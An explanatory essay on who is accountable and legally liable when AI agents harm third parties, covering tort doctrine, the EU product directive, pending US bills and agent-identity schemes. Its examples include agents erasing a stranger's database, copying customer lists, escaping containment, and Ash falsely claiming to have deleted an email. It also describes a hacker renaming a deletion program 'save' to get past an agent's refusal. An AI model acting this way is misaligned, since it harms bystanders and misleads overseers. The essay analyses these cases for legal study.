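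Two parties meet an obligation to do something together only if both attempt it, and they meet a prohibition on doing it if at least one of them doesn't. A contract that required and forbade the same joint act at the same moment would therefore be broken whatever they did. For example, one clause might require the buyer's agent to erase its log with the shop's cooperation, while another forbids it to do so. An investigator who applied a rule for blame to this contract would find a violation every time, even though nobody could have complied. Someone therefore has to rule out conflicting duties before assigning blame. The algorithm by Vasconcelos and colleagues could find this conflict. If a conflict is discovered only after the harm, the fault probably lies with whoever wrote the contract.

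Kharraz and colleagues also use the language to count how many violations each party caused. This count would help a shop and a regular supplier compare their records at the end of the year. But the language handles only two parties, who act in step and have accepted the same contract. The eleven owners have no contract with one another, and some of them may have none with the shop.

### Does a chain of responsibility have an end?

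Harm often comes from a chain in which each party responds to the one before. Mark Burgess developed Promise Theory, a theory of cooperation, about twenty years ago, and applied it to such chains in August 2026, after reports of AI agents escaping containment. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the rule that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. An agent is a person, a program or anything else that acts independently, and a promise is any signal of what an agent intends to do.

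He argues that the party receiving something is therefore responsible for accepting it, which he calls the Downstream Principle. If someone throws a ball, the catcher decides whether to catch it. When the buyer's agent looks for prices, the model's provider is responsible for accepting the prompt and responding to it. The software around the model is responsible for acting on the model's proposal, which it could have rejected. The shop's server receives the agent's request, so its configuration is responsible for allowing access.

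Under the Downstream Principle, an owner cannot escape responsibility with the common excuse that the model suggested opening the customer list, because her agent's software didn't have to follow the suggestion. The principle also differs from the rule used by the Who&When experts, who chose the earliest decisive error. If a vague instruction from the buyer leads a comparison company's agent to copy the list, the error under their rule might be the instruction, but under the Downstream Principle the company that accepted the instruction is responsible.

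The step involving the shop is harder to accept. The technician's mistake let the server hand over the customer list, but it gave nobody the privilege of taking it. The shop may be at fault for leaving the list exposed, and so may an owner whose agent copied it. One party's ability to refuse a request doesn't remove the other's duty not to make it. The principle also assumes that refusing is possible, but a server that has to process each request before rejecting it can fail if it receives too many.

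Burgess is not entirely consistent about where responsibility ends. He writes that the AI agent has "the ultimate responsibility" to protect its user and to clean up any mess involving third parties. He also gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, and final responsibility to the user for choosing to use the chain. Yet he concludes that with many agents there may be "no unique and logical end to a chain of responsibility". One can reconcile these statements by treating the end as a convention, since a society can decide that responsibility ends with the owner even though the chain of causes may have no natural end. Burgess seems to allow for this, since he says that courts will still have to settle disputes and that proof of negligence could shift the blame.

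### Giving an account and debating it

Cranefield and Oren think that researchers on multi-agent systems have focused too much on working out who was responsible and too little on what should happen before and after. In April 2026 they proposed that agents should be able to take part in accountability themselves. In the scholarship they review, accountability is a relation between a party that must give an account and a party entitled to demand one. The first party explains what it did, both debate the explanation, and then the second party reaches a judgment.

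The judgment may lead to a sanction, or the party that caused the problem might put it right, pay compensation or change its practices so that it doesn't happen again. Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a fictional earthquake rescue. A supply robot takes a longer route to make way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow a new survey only if its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

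No robot broke a rule, so looking for a culprit would not help. Instead, the operator changes the rule and sends the supplies by air. She also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working, and her supervisor asks her to explain. She had not consulted a maintenance technician. The example is invented, so it doesn't show that the process works, but it shows how people could learn from a failure that was nobody's fault and then hold the person who fixed it to the same standard.

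An agent that may have to explain itself must keep suitable records, but Cranefield and Oren do not specify what those records should contain. An account may be false, like Ash's claim to have deleted an email, so the debate is most useful if the questioner has some evidence of its own. The debate also takes time. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late. Holding the driver to account may bring some compensation if the passenger missed an expensive flight, but in many other cases the effort can outweigh the benefits.

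The shop could use this process with the eleven owners. Suppose one says she set her agent to 20 requests a second because the shop's own page allowed it. Another admits he ignored a warning the week before. A third can't say what his agent was doing because he kept no record. All three agents have the same degree of responsibility, 1/6, but the shop has learned that it should correct its page, seek compensation from the second owner and ask the third to keep a log.

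The owners may also ignore the shop's questions. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, from hard accountability, where it can also face sanctions or have to pay compensation. A manager can hold an employee accountable in both ways, and a platform may be able to do the same with its members. The shop can do neither with a stranger whose agent visited once, unless a contract or a court gives it some power to do so.

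## Who is liable in law when an agent harms a third party?

A court can make someone pay for harming a stranger, mainly through tort law, which requires people to compensate others for certain harms whether or not they have a contract.

Suppose the buyer this time uses an agent that a price-comparison company has set up, instead of running her own. She asks it which washing machines last longest. The agent finds a server where a retired engineer keeps twenty years of repair records as a hobby. When its query fails, the agent sends a command meant to repair the database, but the command erases the records. Restoring them costs the engineer $8,000.

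The comparison company owns the agent, another company provides the model, and the buyer is only a user. All three were doing something lawful. The engineer has no contract with any of them, so he can't sue for breach of contract and has to show that they owed him some other legal duty.

### A similar accident in 1999

*Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999) begins with nearly the same case, except that the client who sues has a contract with the person who sent the agent. A consultant sends agents across a network to collect information about clients' servers, and one agent damages a remote system. The client sues the consultant, who blames the agents' developers.

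Heckman and Wobbrock expected "my agent did it" to fail as a defence, because courts had already rejected similar excuses about computers. They thought users would then blame designers. They also worried that nobody could watch or recall an agent on a distant machine. They noted that many state laws against unauthorised access cover harmless visits as well as malicious ones. In another of their scenarios, an agent refuses a hacker's command to delete files, so the hacker names a deletion program "save" and the agent runs it. Jarvis made a comparable mistake in 2026 with the email containing a social security number.

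Their remedies included making agents ask their users before entering a site and slowing the agents down enough for people to supervise them. They admitted that asking every time would be impractical for an agent that visits many servers. They mostly had in mind a single designer of the whole agent, whereas the engineer has to deal with one company that trained the model and another that connected it to tools.

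### What the engineer must prove

American law offers him four main routes, though the details differ between states.

| Route | What he must prove | Most likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Someone working for the defendant wronged him while doing that work | Owner |
| Negligence | The defendant owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Owner or provider |
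| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and stays highly dangerous even when people take care, and that danger caused the harm | Provider |
| Product liability | The defendant supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | Provider, or an owner that also sells the agent |

A claim against the buyer would be weak on every legal ground, because she sold nothing, employed nobody and asked an ordinary question. She might have been negligent if she had told the agent to get the records whatever it took, or had ignored a warning that it was damaging servers.

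### Employee or tool

If a human employee of the comparison company had wiped the server while looking for repair records, the engineer could have sued the company without showing that the company itself was careless. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* illustrates the rule's limits with a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a patron's arm by working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agent's repair command seems closer to the first case, because the agent was still working on its assigned task.

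But the rule applies only if the employee did something wrongful, and Weil points out that an AI system has no duties in tort to breach. He thinks the engineer can't use the rule for now.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) is more favourable to victims. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and the law firm concludes that the user is responsible for what the program does. This reasoning works better for contracts than for accidents. If a company's agent places an order, the order probably binds the company, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a Canadian tribunal held an airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. But if someone's ladder falls on a neighbour's car, the neighbour usually still has to show that the ladder's owner was careless with it.

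The rest of agency law mostly concerns people who deal with each other. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a principal, the person an agent acts for, can be bound by apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe the agent has authority to act. The engineer was asleep and had no such belief, so ratification might help him more. It applies when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act. If the agent copied some records before erasing them, and the company published the copies knowing how the agent got them, a court could treat the company as having approved the agent's act.

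As agents become more autonomous, the law may move closer to treating them like employees. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) think that a negligence rule combined with this kind of employer's liability may suit such agents better than product law. They also note that a principal is not normally liable in this way for an independent contractor. A comparison company that rents its agent from someone else could argue that it hired a contractor.

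### How much care was reasonable?

Negligence is probably the engineer's best claim under current American law. He could argue that the comparison company chose the agent without checking how it behaves, which Gabison and Xian call negligent selection, or that it failed to monitor the agent, which is negligent supervision. Gabison and Xian think supervision is the better theory if the agent recruited other agents, since no human chose them. He could also argue that the provider trained the model carelessly or released it without adequate safeguards.

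Heckman and Wobbrock mention a common test of reasonable care, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a company's agent causes $8,000 of damage in one job out of 100,000, so the expected damage is 8 cents a job. If the company could have blocked every command that changes files on outside servers for 1 cent a job, it was careless not to do so. It probably wasn't careless if the only effective precaution was having a person watch each job for $2.

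The engineer doesn't know how often the agent damages servers, and the company may not know either. Weil adds that it is hard to say what counts as reasonable care in training and containing an advanced model when its developers can't verify whether it is aligned (whether it reliably has the aims they intended). The defendants also hold most of the evidence.

Foreseeability has become easier to prove. In 1999, Heckman and Wobbrock thought a designer might escape liability because nobody could predict everything an adaptive agent would do, much the same reason Matthias gave five years later. But the law requires the designer to have foreseen only the kind of injury, not its extent, and damage to an outside server is now a familiar kind. Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have said publicly that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking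 actions their users never authorised, and that third parties may be harmed. Such statements will make it harder for those companies to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

The company could also argue that the engineer left his database open to commands from strangers. In most American states, that would reduce his compensation. If a court found him 60% at fault, he would recover 40% of his loss, or $3,200, in a state that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, and nothing in a state that bars claimants who are more than half at fault.

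A court may also ask whether an employee was supposed to be watching the agent. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for faults in a system that nobody could realistically supervise. If the company's night operator had four hundred agents on her screen, blaming her would do little to establish whether the company had taken reasonable care.

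### Is running an agent a dangerous activity?

The engineer wouldn't have to argue about reasonable care if the law treated running agents like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, because people who do these things are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Weil wants frontier AI companies to face rules like those for keepers of wild animals.

A court would probably not treat using an agent to compare washing machines as abnormally dangerous. Most such errands do no serious harm, and the activity becomes harder to call uncommon as more people use agents. The case for calling an activity abnormally dangerous is much stronger when a provider tests a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards reduced, which is the situation Weil is writing about.

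Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether somebody can answer for them. The proposal draws on medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, while a high-risk system whose owner controls it is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. A harmless system that nobody owns is like a fox, which medieval people largely tolerated. A dangerous system beyond anyone's control is like a wolf, which they tried to eliminate.

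Everyone assumed that the agent the engineer encountered was harmless. Under traditional American and English law, the owner of an ordinary dog is strictly liable for the harm it does if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. A provider that had seen its model erase databases in tests would be in a similar position, though courts would have to extend the rule from animals to software.

### A defective agent

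Under American product liability law, a person harmed by a defective product can sue the seller without having bought it. Heckman and Wobbrock saw several obstacles for people harmed by software. The law traditionally covered tangible products and excluded services, so it might cover a mass-market agent but not a custom-built one. Most states also excluded purely financial losses, so the engineer's claim could depend on whether the court regards his records as damaged property or his repair bill as a purely financial loss.

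Courts have since become more willing to treat AI as a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025.

The engineer must still show a defect. The provider released the model in the condition it intended, so the engineer would have to argue that the design was defective. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998, influential American guidance has been to judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The engineer might have to propose a safer design and show that it would not have made the agent much less useful. An obvious proposal is a limit on commands to outside servers, but that limit belongs in the software around the model, so the provider can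 argue that the comparison company's product was defective instead.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must have it in national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An agent already on the market by then stays under the old rules, unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

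Suppose the engineer lives in Germany and the accident happens in 2027, with an agent that the comparison company has just launched there. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. The comparison company is a manufacturer if it developed the agent, even for its own use. The provider can also be liable if the defect is in the model, because the model is a component. If both are liable, the engineer can claim the full amount from either. The buyer isn't liable under the directive.

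The engineer must prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He does not have to show that anybody was careless. An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, the court considers any ability the agent has to keep learning after its release.

The directive's Article 9 deals with evidence. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what he has to prove:

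- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the engineer shows that what he alleges is likely.

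The company can rebut all these presumptions. In the engineer's case, the "obvious malfunction" rule could help him, because an agent that erases a stranger's database while answering a question about washing machines has clearly malfunctioned. He might not need to explain why the agent sent the command, which replaying it may not reveal.

The company has a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. This defence is probably weaker for a kind of failure that was widely reported in 2026.

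The directive's main weakness here is that it covers only damage to natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It also excludes property that somebody uses exclusively for work, and data that they use for work. The engineer qualifies because the records were for a hobby. If he had used them to run a repair business, he could not recover their value under the directive. The washing-machine shop and Hugging Face could not use the directive and would have to rely on each country's ordinary tort law.

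### When nobody meant to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, and the engineer's loss is large enough. But the access must also be intentional, and, as with the agent that picked its own shop, nobody at either company knew the agent would visit his server.

According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay think courts can overcome this problem because courts have always inferred intention from conduct and attributed it to corporations, which have no minds. They propose that a court should consider how far the system departed from what a human directed, whether it persisted despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. The court would attribute the intention to a person or company behind the agent, which would remain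 a tool.

By these criteria, the repair command could well count as intentional, since the agent kept going after it met an obstacle. Treating it as intentional may be acceptable when the result is an $8,000 bill, but is harder to accept in a criminal case. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts at a congressional event in October warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent did something unlawful.

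Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026). The engineer would still have to prove the rest of his case.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the anti-hacking statute to operators (roughly the owners in the engineer's case) who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not implement reasonable safeguards.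 The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

The rule for operators is puzzling because its wording requires the agent to act recklessly. Recklessness normally means knowing about a risk and ignoring it, so a court might have to attribute a state of mind to a program. Hawley's earlier outline, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, was clearer because it made users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". Under that version, the comparison company would probably be liable if it had seen its agent overwrite other people's files last month and kept it running. The rule for developers is close to negligence, so the engineer would have to argue about which safeguards were reasonable.

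The bill is not law. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported its introduction, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which also deals with hacking by agents. The senators' bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and they would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain. President Trump also opposes measures that he thinks would hinder the industry.

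### A missing name and a long chain

The engineer needs a defendant for any of these claims, but his log may show only an address at a cloud company. In the United States, he can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make the cloud company identify its customer, but the lawyer may cost more than the records are worth. The European disclosure rules help little at this stage because they mainly require evidence from somebody he has already sued.

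Weil observes that Hugging Face had none of these practical problems once OpenAI came forward. OpenAI had identified itself, could afford to pay, and had publicly described how it reduced the models' safeguards. He still thinks fault would be difficult to prove.

The engineer's case would be harder if the comparison company's agent had passed the question to a second company's agent, which used a third company's agent to query the database. Srinivasan argues that existing doctrines fit this situation badly. The law on component parts is based on a manufacturer picking the parts before selling the product, but here an agent picked them during the job. Agency law depends on a person having authorised the act, and no human chose this combination. AB 316 stops each company from blaming its AI, but does not determine which of them should pay.

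Heckman and Wobbrock note that if several people's successive acts led to a harm, the law may require those people, not the victim, to prove who was responsible. This would spare the engineer from reconstructing the chain, but he would still need to find the companies in it. Srinivasan wants legislators to require systems that record how agents interact.

### Contracts that move the bill

Providers often try to pass these risks on to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability* describes this as the usual arrangement, in which vendors disclaim liability for errors and businesses implicitly accept the risk when they deploy the product.

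Such terms need not bind the engineer, because he never agreed to them. A contract between the provider and the comparison company can settle which of them ultimately bears a loss, but it can't remove the provider's duty to somebody else. If a court orders the provider to pay him $8,000, the provider must pay and can then try to recover the money from the comparison company. If that company has gone bankrupt, the provider bears the loss. The European directive also expressly forbids contracts that limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

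The terms can still hurt the engineer indirectly. A provider that expects its customers to pay for any harm has less reason to make its model safer, and those customers may be small companies with no insurance. Gabison and Xian cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that once the law is clear, the parties can divide the risks between themselves by contract. That may work for the provider and the comparison company, but the engineer had no chance to bargain with either.

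The AI LEAD Act, an earlier American bill, lists in its table of contents parts on developers' liability, deployers' liability and unconscionable limits on liability (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). The part on unconscionable limits would mainly help the provider's customers, because the engineer has signed nothing that could limit his claim.

### Does the law need to change?

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, thinks existing legal principles can handle such cases if courts trace the human choices behind them. His 2026 paper, as described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, sets out five layers of choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and care after release. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable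 harm and how to divide responsibility.

In the engineer's case, this would direct attention to a provider that rewarded its model for finishing tasks, a comparison company that let the model send commands to outside servers, and whoever should have noticed earlier accidents. It would probably clear the buyer. Hilbert doesn't expect it to produce exact percentages, which seems wise because formal measures of responsibility depend so much on how the situation is modeled.

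The engineer can't answer Hilbert's questions because the companies hold the evidence. Hilbert acknowledges this gap, along with those created by long supply chains, systems that change after release, and courts that take years. For some of these gaps, he suggests a presumption that companies must rebut by showing they took adequate care, or an arrangement like the American law on toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole bill. His principles may well be old, but they would need these new rules to work. Tracing choices also doesn't help if everyone took reasonable care and the agent erased the records anyway.

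Rossini argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026) that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models. The engineer's case makes this plausible because the model provider chose neither his server nor the agent's task, can describe its model as a mere component, and shifts the cost to someone else by contract.

But when a provider escapes liability, someone else may be the right party to hold liable. Gabison and Xian discuss the principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. They think this is often the provider, because users can't inspect or change a model, but they also note that providers can't anticipate how customers will deploy it. If the comparison company could have blocked the repair command for 1 cent, perhaps it should pay instead of the provider.

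Existing law may also make developers liable in more cases than it seems to. Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Until courts decide such cases, nobody can be sure how large the gap is.

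Weil proposes strict liability, which would remove the need to prove fault. The engineer would no longer need to know what careful training looks like, and the provider would have a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to require. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley also wants developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers, whereas the White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments.

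Hyperdimensional raises the objection that innovation depends on limits to liability. It points out that American law protected vaccines, rocket launches and internet platforms from many claims, and warns that suits against software companies could halt the country's most dynamic industry. Such suits may slow innovation, but if the law protects the provider, the engineer bears the $8,000 loss himself, although he doesn't benefit from the agent. A better objection is that strict liability could make a provider pay for what others did with its model, for example after several strangers had downloaded and modified an open model.

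Insurance might make strict liability easier to bear. The panel that Keith describes discussed a scheme for catastrophic risks based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident. For small accidents like the engineer's, a fund that paid victims before anyone settled who was at fault might be more useful than any of these doctrines, especially if it also paid them when nobody could identify the agent.

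### When the parties live in different countries

Heckman and Wobbrock wrote in 1999 that liability rules usually differed from country to country. Suppose the engineer is in Germany, the comparison company is in Ohio and serves only Americans, and the provider is in California.

He first needs a court that can hear the case. He can sue each company in its home state, which means hiring American lawyers. He could try a German court because the damage happened in Germany, but he might then have to take its judgment to Ohio to collect the money. An American court may refuse to enforce the judgment if it thinks the German court lacked jurisdiction over the company.

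The court must also decide which country's law applies. Under the European Union's Rome II Regulation, a German court would usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. If the engineer rents his server in an Irish data centre, the parties can dispute whether the damage occurred in Germany or Ireland.

Under a special rule for product claims, the applicable law depends on where the product was marketed. If the agent was on sale where the victim lives, that country's law normally applies, and the directive lets him sue an importer or the manufacturer's European representative when the manufacturer is outside Europe. But nobody sold this agent in Germany, so the court might apply Ohio law, and there may be no importer to sue. The engineer could lose the benefit of the European presumptions because the comparison company had no customers in Europe, even though its agent could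 reach servers there.

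## Can agents be made traceable to their owners without ending anonymity?

If an agent erases a retired engineer's repair records, he can't sue until he learns who owns the agent, and his log may show only an IP address belonging to a cloud company. He could identify the owner if agents had to carry their owners' names, but then a woman looking for a washing machine would have to give her name to every shop whose prices her agent compared, which she doesn't have to do when she looks in their windows.

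One compromise is for an agent to prove that it has a traceable owner, while a third party holds the owner's name and releases it only under certain conditions. This is technically possible, but it does nothing about owners who never register their agents, and registered owners remain anonymous only as long as the third party behaves properly.

The engineer needs to know which agent sent the command, because thousands may use the same service. He needs to know who owned the agent, or at least be able to have a court find out. He also needs to know what the owner had allowed, since an owner who authorised repairs on strangers' databases is in a worse position than one whose agent exceeded its instructions.

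### Signed web requests

An agent can call itself Google Chrome because a web request normally carries whatever name the sender chooses. Web Bot Auth, a proposal before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adds a signature that is hard to forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the aim as letting servers verify the identity of automated visitors. With the washing-machine shop, it would work like this:

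1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public key in a directory at a standard address on its website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the matching private key. It also adds a line called Signature-Agent, defined in the next version of the IETF draft, which helps the server find the directory.
3. The shop's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the sender had the private key, and nobody has altered the signed parts of the request.
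4. The shop decides whether to answer.

A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets the company publish a card with its identity, the agent's purpose, the expected request rate and the keys. A shop could compare the stated rate with the actual one. But the company fills in the card itself, and a signed request doesn't show that the card is accurate.

The signature identifies whoever controls the key, which is often a company with many customers. When OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs a request, for example, the shop can confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent but can't tell which customer sent it. If the buyer ran her own agent and published the key on her own website, every signature would be traceable to her, and she would lose her anonymity.

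### Identifiers and delegation credentials

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. If the agent had shown one, the engineer could give it to the provider, which could look up the customer who started that session. He could report the problem or ask the provider to stop the agent without learning the customer's name.

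An identifier doesn't by itself show what the owner allowed. Tobin South and colleagues addressed this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by adding agent credentials and a chain of delegation that others can verify to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used systems for logging in and giving programs limited access to accounts. The buyer's credential might allow her agent to read prices and order one washing machine for up to €500 before Friday.

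The shop doesn't have to see the user's name. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a user could visit a site anonymously, her agent should by default show only that somebody has authorised it. An identity provider, a company that has checked who she is, could vouch for her.

| Mechanism | Which agent? | On whose behalf? | With what permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Whoever holds the key, often a whole service | Only if the owner has her own key | Not shown |
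| Agent identifier | One running instance | The issuer may be able to look it up | Not shown by the number alone |
| Delegation credential | The agent it was issued to | The owner, or an identity provider that knows her | The owner's grant and its limits |

### One request from the buyer to the shop

Suppose the buyer's agent hires a price-comparison company's agent to do the searching.

1. The buyer logs in to her identity provider and grants her agent permission to read prices and spend up to €500 before Friday. The provider signs the grant.
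2. Her agent signs a narrower grant for the comparison agent, which may read prices today but may not buy anything.
3. The comparison agent asks the shop for its price list. It signs the request and attaches both grants.
4. The shop's server checks the three signatures and the expiry dates. It also checks that her agent really was the one that received the first grant, that the second grant is no wider than the first, and that the request falls within both.

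The shop now knows that the comparison company's agent sent the request and that the agent's authority goes back to somebody the identity provider knows. This would repair the chain of delegation described earlier, in which the log traced the request no further back than the comparison company. If the agent tries to place an order, the server can refuse because the second grant doesn't cover orders.

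### What a valid signature does not prove

All three signatures could be valid even if the buyer never wanted the request, because an agent still signs as usual after a stranger has taken it over.

The permission may also be out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation that lasts several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller could have verified the agent's credential and still made a deal the buyer no longer allowed. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents confirm their authority before the final commitment, and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

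A signed permission can also be ambiguous, because two agents might interpret "place an order" differently, just as they might interpret "erase" differently.

Finally, the buyer can't delegate a privilege she doesn't have. If her credential authorized the agent to read any file it found, the shop's customers could use it to find out whom to complain about, but it wouldn't give the agent the right to copy their addresses.

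### Splitting the owner's identity between two agencies

In most of these schemes, a company knows who the owner is. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that divides this knowledge between two government agencies, an approach it calls split-knowledge binding. Its first author runs a company that helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the other authors work for state institutions involved in it. The paper dates from July 2026, before a public launch planned for that quarter, and reports no measurements of the system's performance.

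1. The owner proves her identity, including by a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number for her but no name.
2. The Center creates a digital identity linked to that number. She installs the Center's software on her own machine and registers a public key for each agent.
3. The Center gives each agent a credential showing that it belongs to a verified person. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
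4. When a shop asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to generate a new proof for that call. The shop checks it and keeps a record.

| Holder | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person has the reference number | Which agents are hers |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to that number | Her name |
| China Internet Network Information Center, which issues agents' addresses | Where to reach each agent | The reference number and her name |
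| Shop | Which agent made a call | The reference number and her name |

To find the owner, a legal authority takes the agent's identifier from the shop's record and orders the State Information Center to disclose the reference number. It then orders the ministry to provide the name that matches the number. Only the authority sees both agencies' answers. Neither agency notifies the owner.

The engineer couldn't do this himself. The restriction is justified, according to He and colleagues, because private tracing would also help the platforms and other businesses from which the design protects owners. They are less clear about when an authority should help somebody like the engineer. They argue that fraud, accidental harm and broken contracts all require a way to find the owner, but they also warn about tracing that begins with serious crime and spreads to civil disputes. The engineer's $8,000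 claim is a civil dispute. Registration does him little good if the rules exclude such claims, but many owners could lose their anonymity over fairly small sums if the rules allow them.

### If the two agencies collude

If the ministry and the State Information Center pooled their records, they could identify the owner of every agent registered to an individual, and no cryptography prevents this. As He and colleagues acknowledge, both agencies belong to the same state, and a state able to compel both can identify anyone in the system.

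Splitting the information between two agencies still has some value. A thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of what he needs, and a proper trace requires two orders, so each agency can log the one it receives. But nobody can routinely compare the two logs for signs of abuse, because an inspector who did would hold both halves. One proposal is to give an independent body the power to demand both logs, but the system has no such body.

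A cryptographic alternative would divide the power to reveal a name among several key-holders, so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate. Three who colluded could still reveal every name. He and colleagues concede that this scheme would resist abuse better, but they point out that the state would probably appoint the key-holders and that the national identity service would have to be rebuilt.

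Less information leaks if only one party misbehaves, but some still does. The State Information Center can see that several agents belong to one unnamed person, because they share her reference number. Shops can compare their records of an agent, because it uses the same address everywhere. They can't get the owner's name from the identity system, but the agent's activity may reveal who she is, for example if it books appointments for one household.

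A lawful trace can also lead to the wrong person. The facial check happens once per person, so somebody could pay a student to pass it and then register any number of agents in the student's name. Also, when an agent starts sub-agents that use its software connection, they share its key, so the records can't show which of them acted.

He and colleagues conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts constrain the tracing authority in practice, and they decline to say whether China qualifies. The design protects owners from shops and platforms but gives them very little protection from the state.

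### Sanctions that depend on identity

Once other parties can recognise an agent or its owner, they can withdraw the agent's credentials, exclude it, demand a deposit, require insurance or bring the owner into a dispute procedure. All of these are harder if an owner can easily replace an identity, and none of them affects an unregistered agent unless servers refuse to deal with it.

Revocation works best when servers check a credential at every use. In the Chinese design, an agent with a revoked credential fails at its next checked call. But revocation barely delays an owner who can get another credential in a minute. Tying every credential to a verified person would prevent such quick replacement, and would also let the registry shut down all of that person's agents at once. He et al. call this power a pseudonymous kill switch. The State Information Center is supposed to use it only when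 authorised agencies formally ask, but the rules on who may ask and how an owner can appeal are unsettled.

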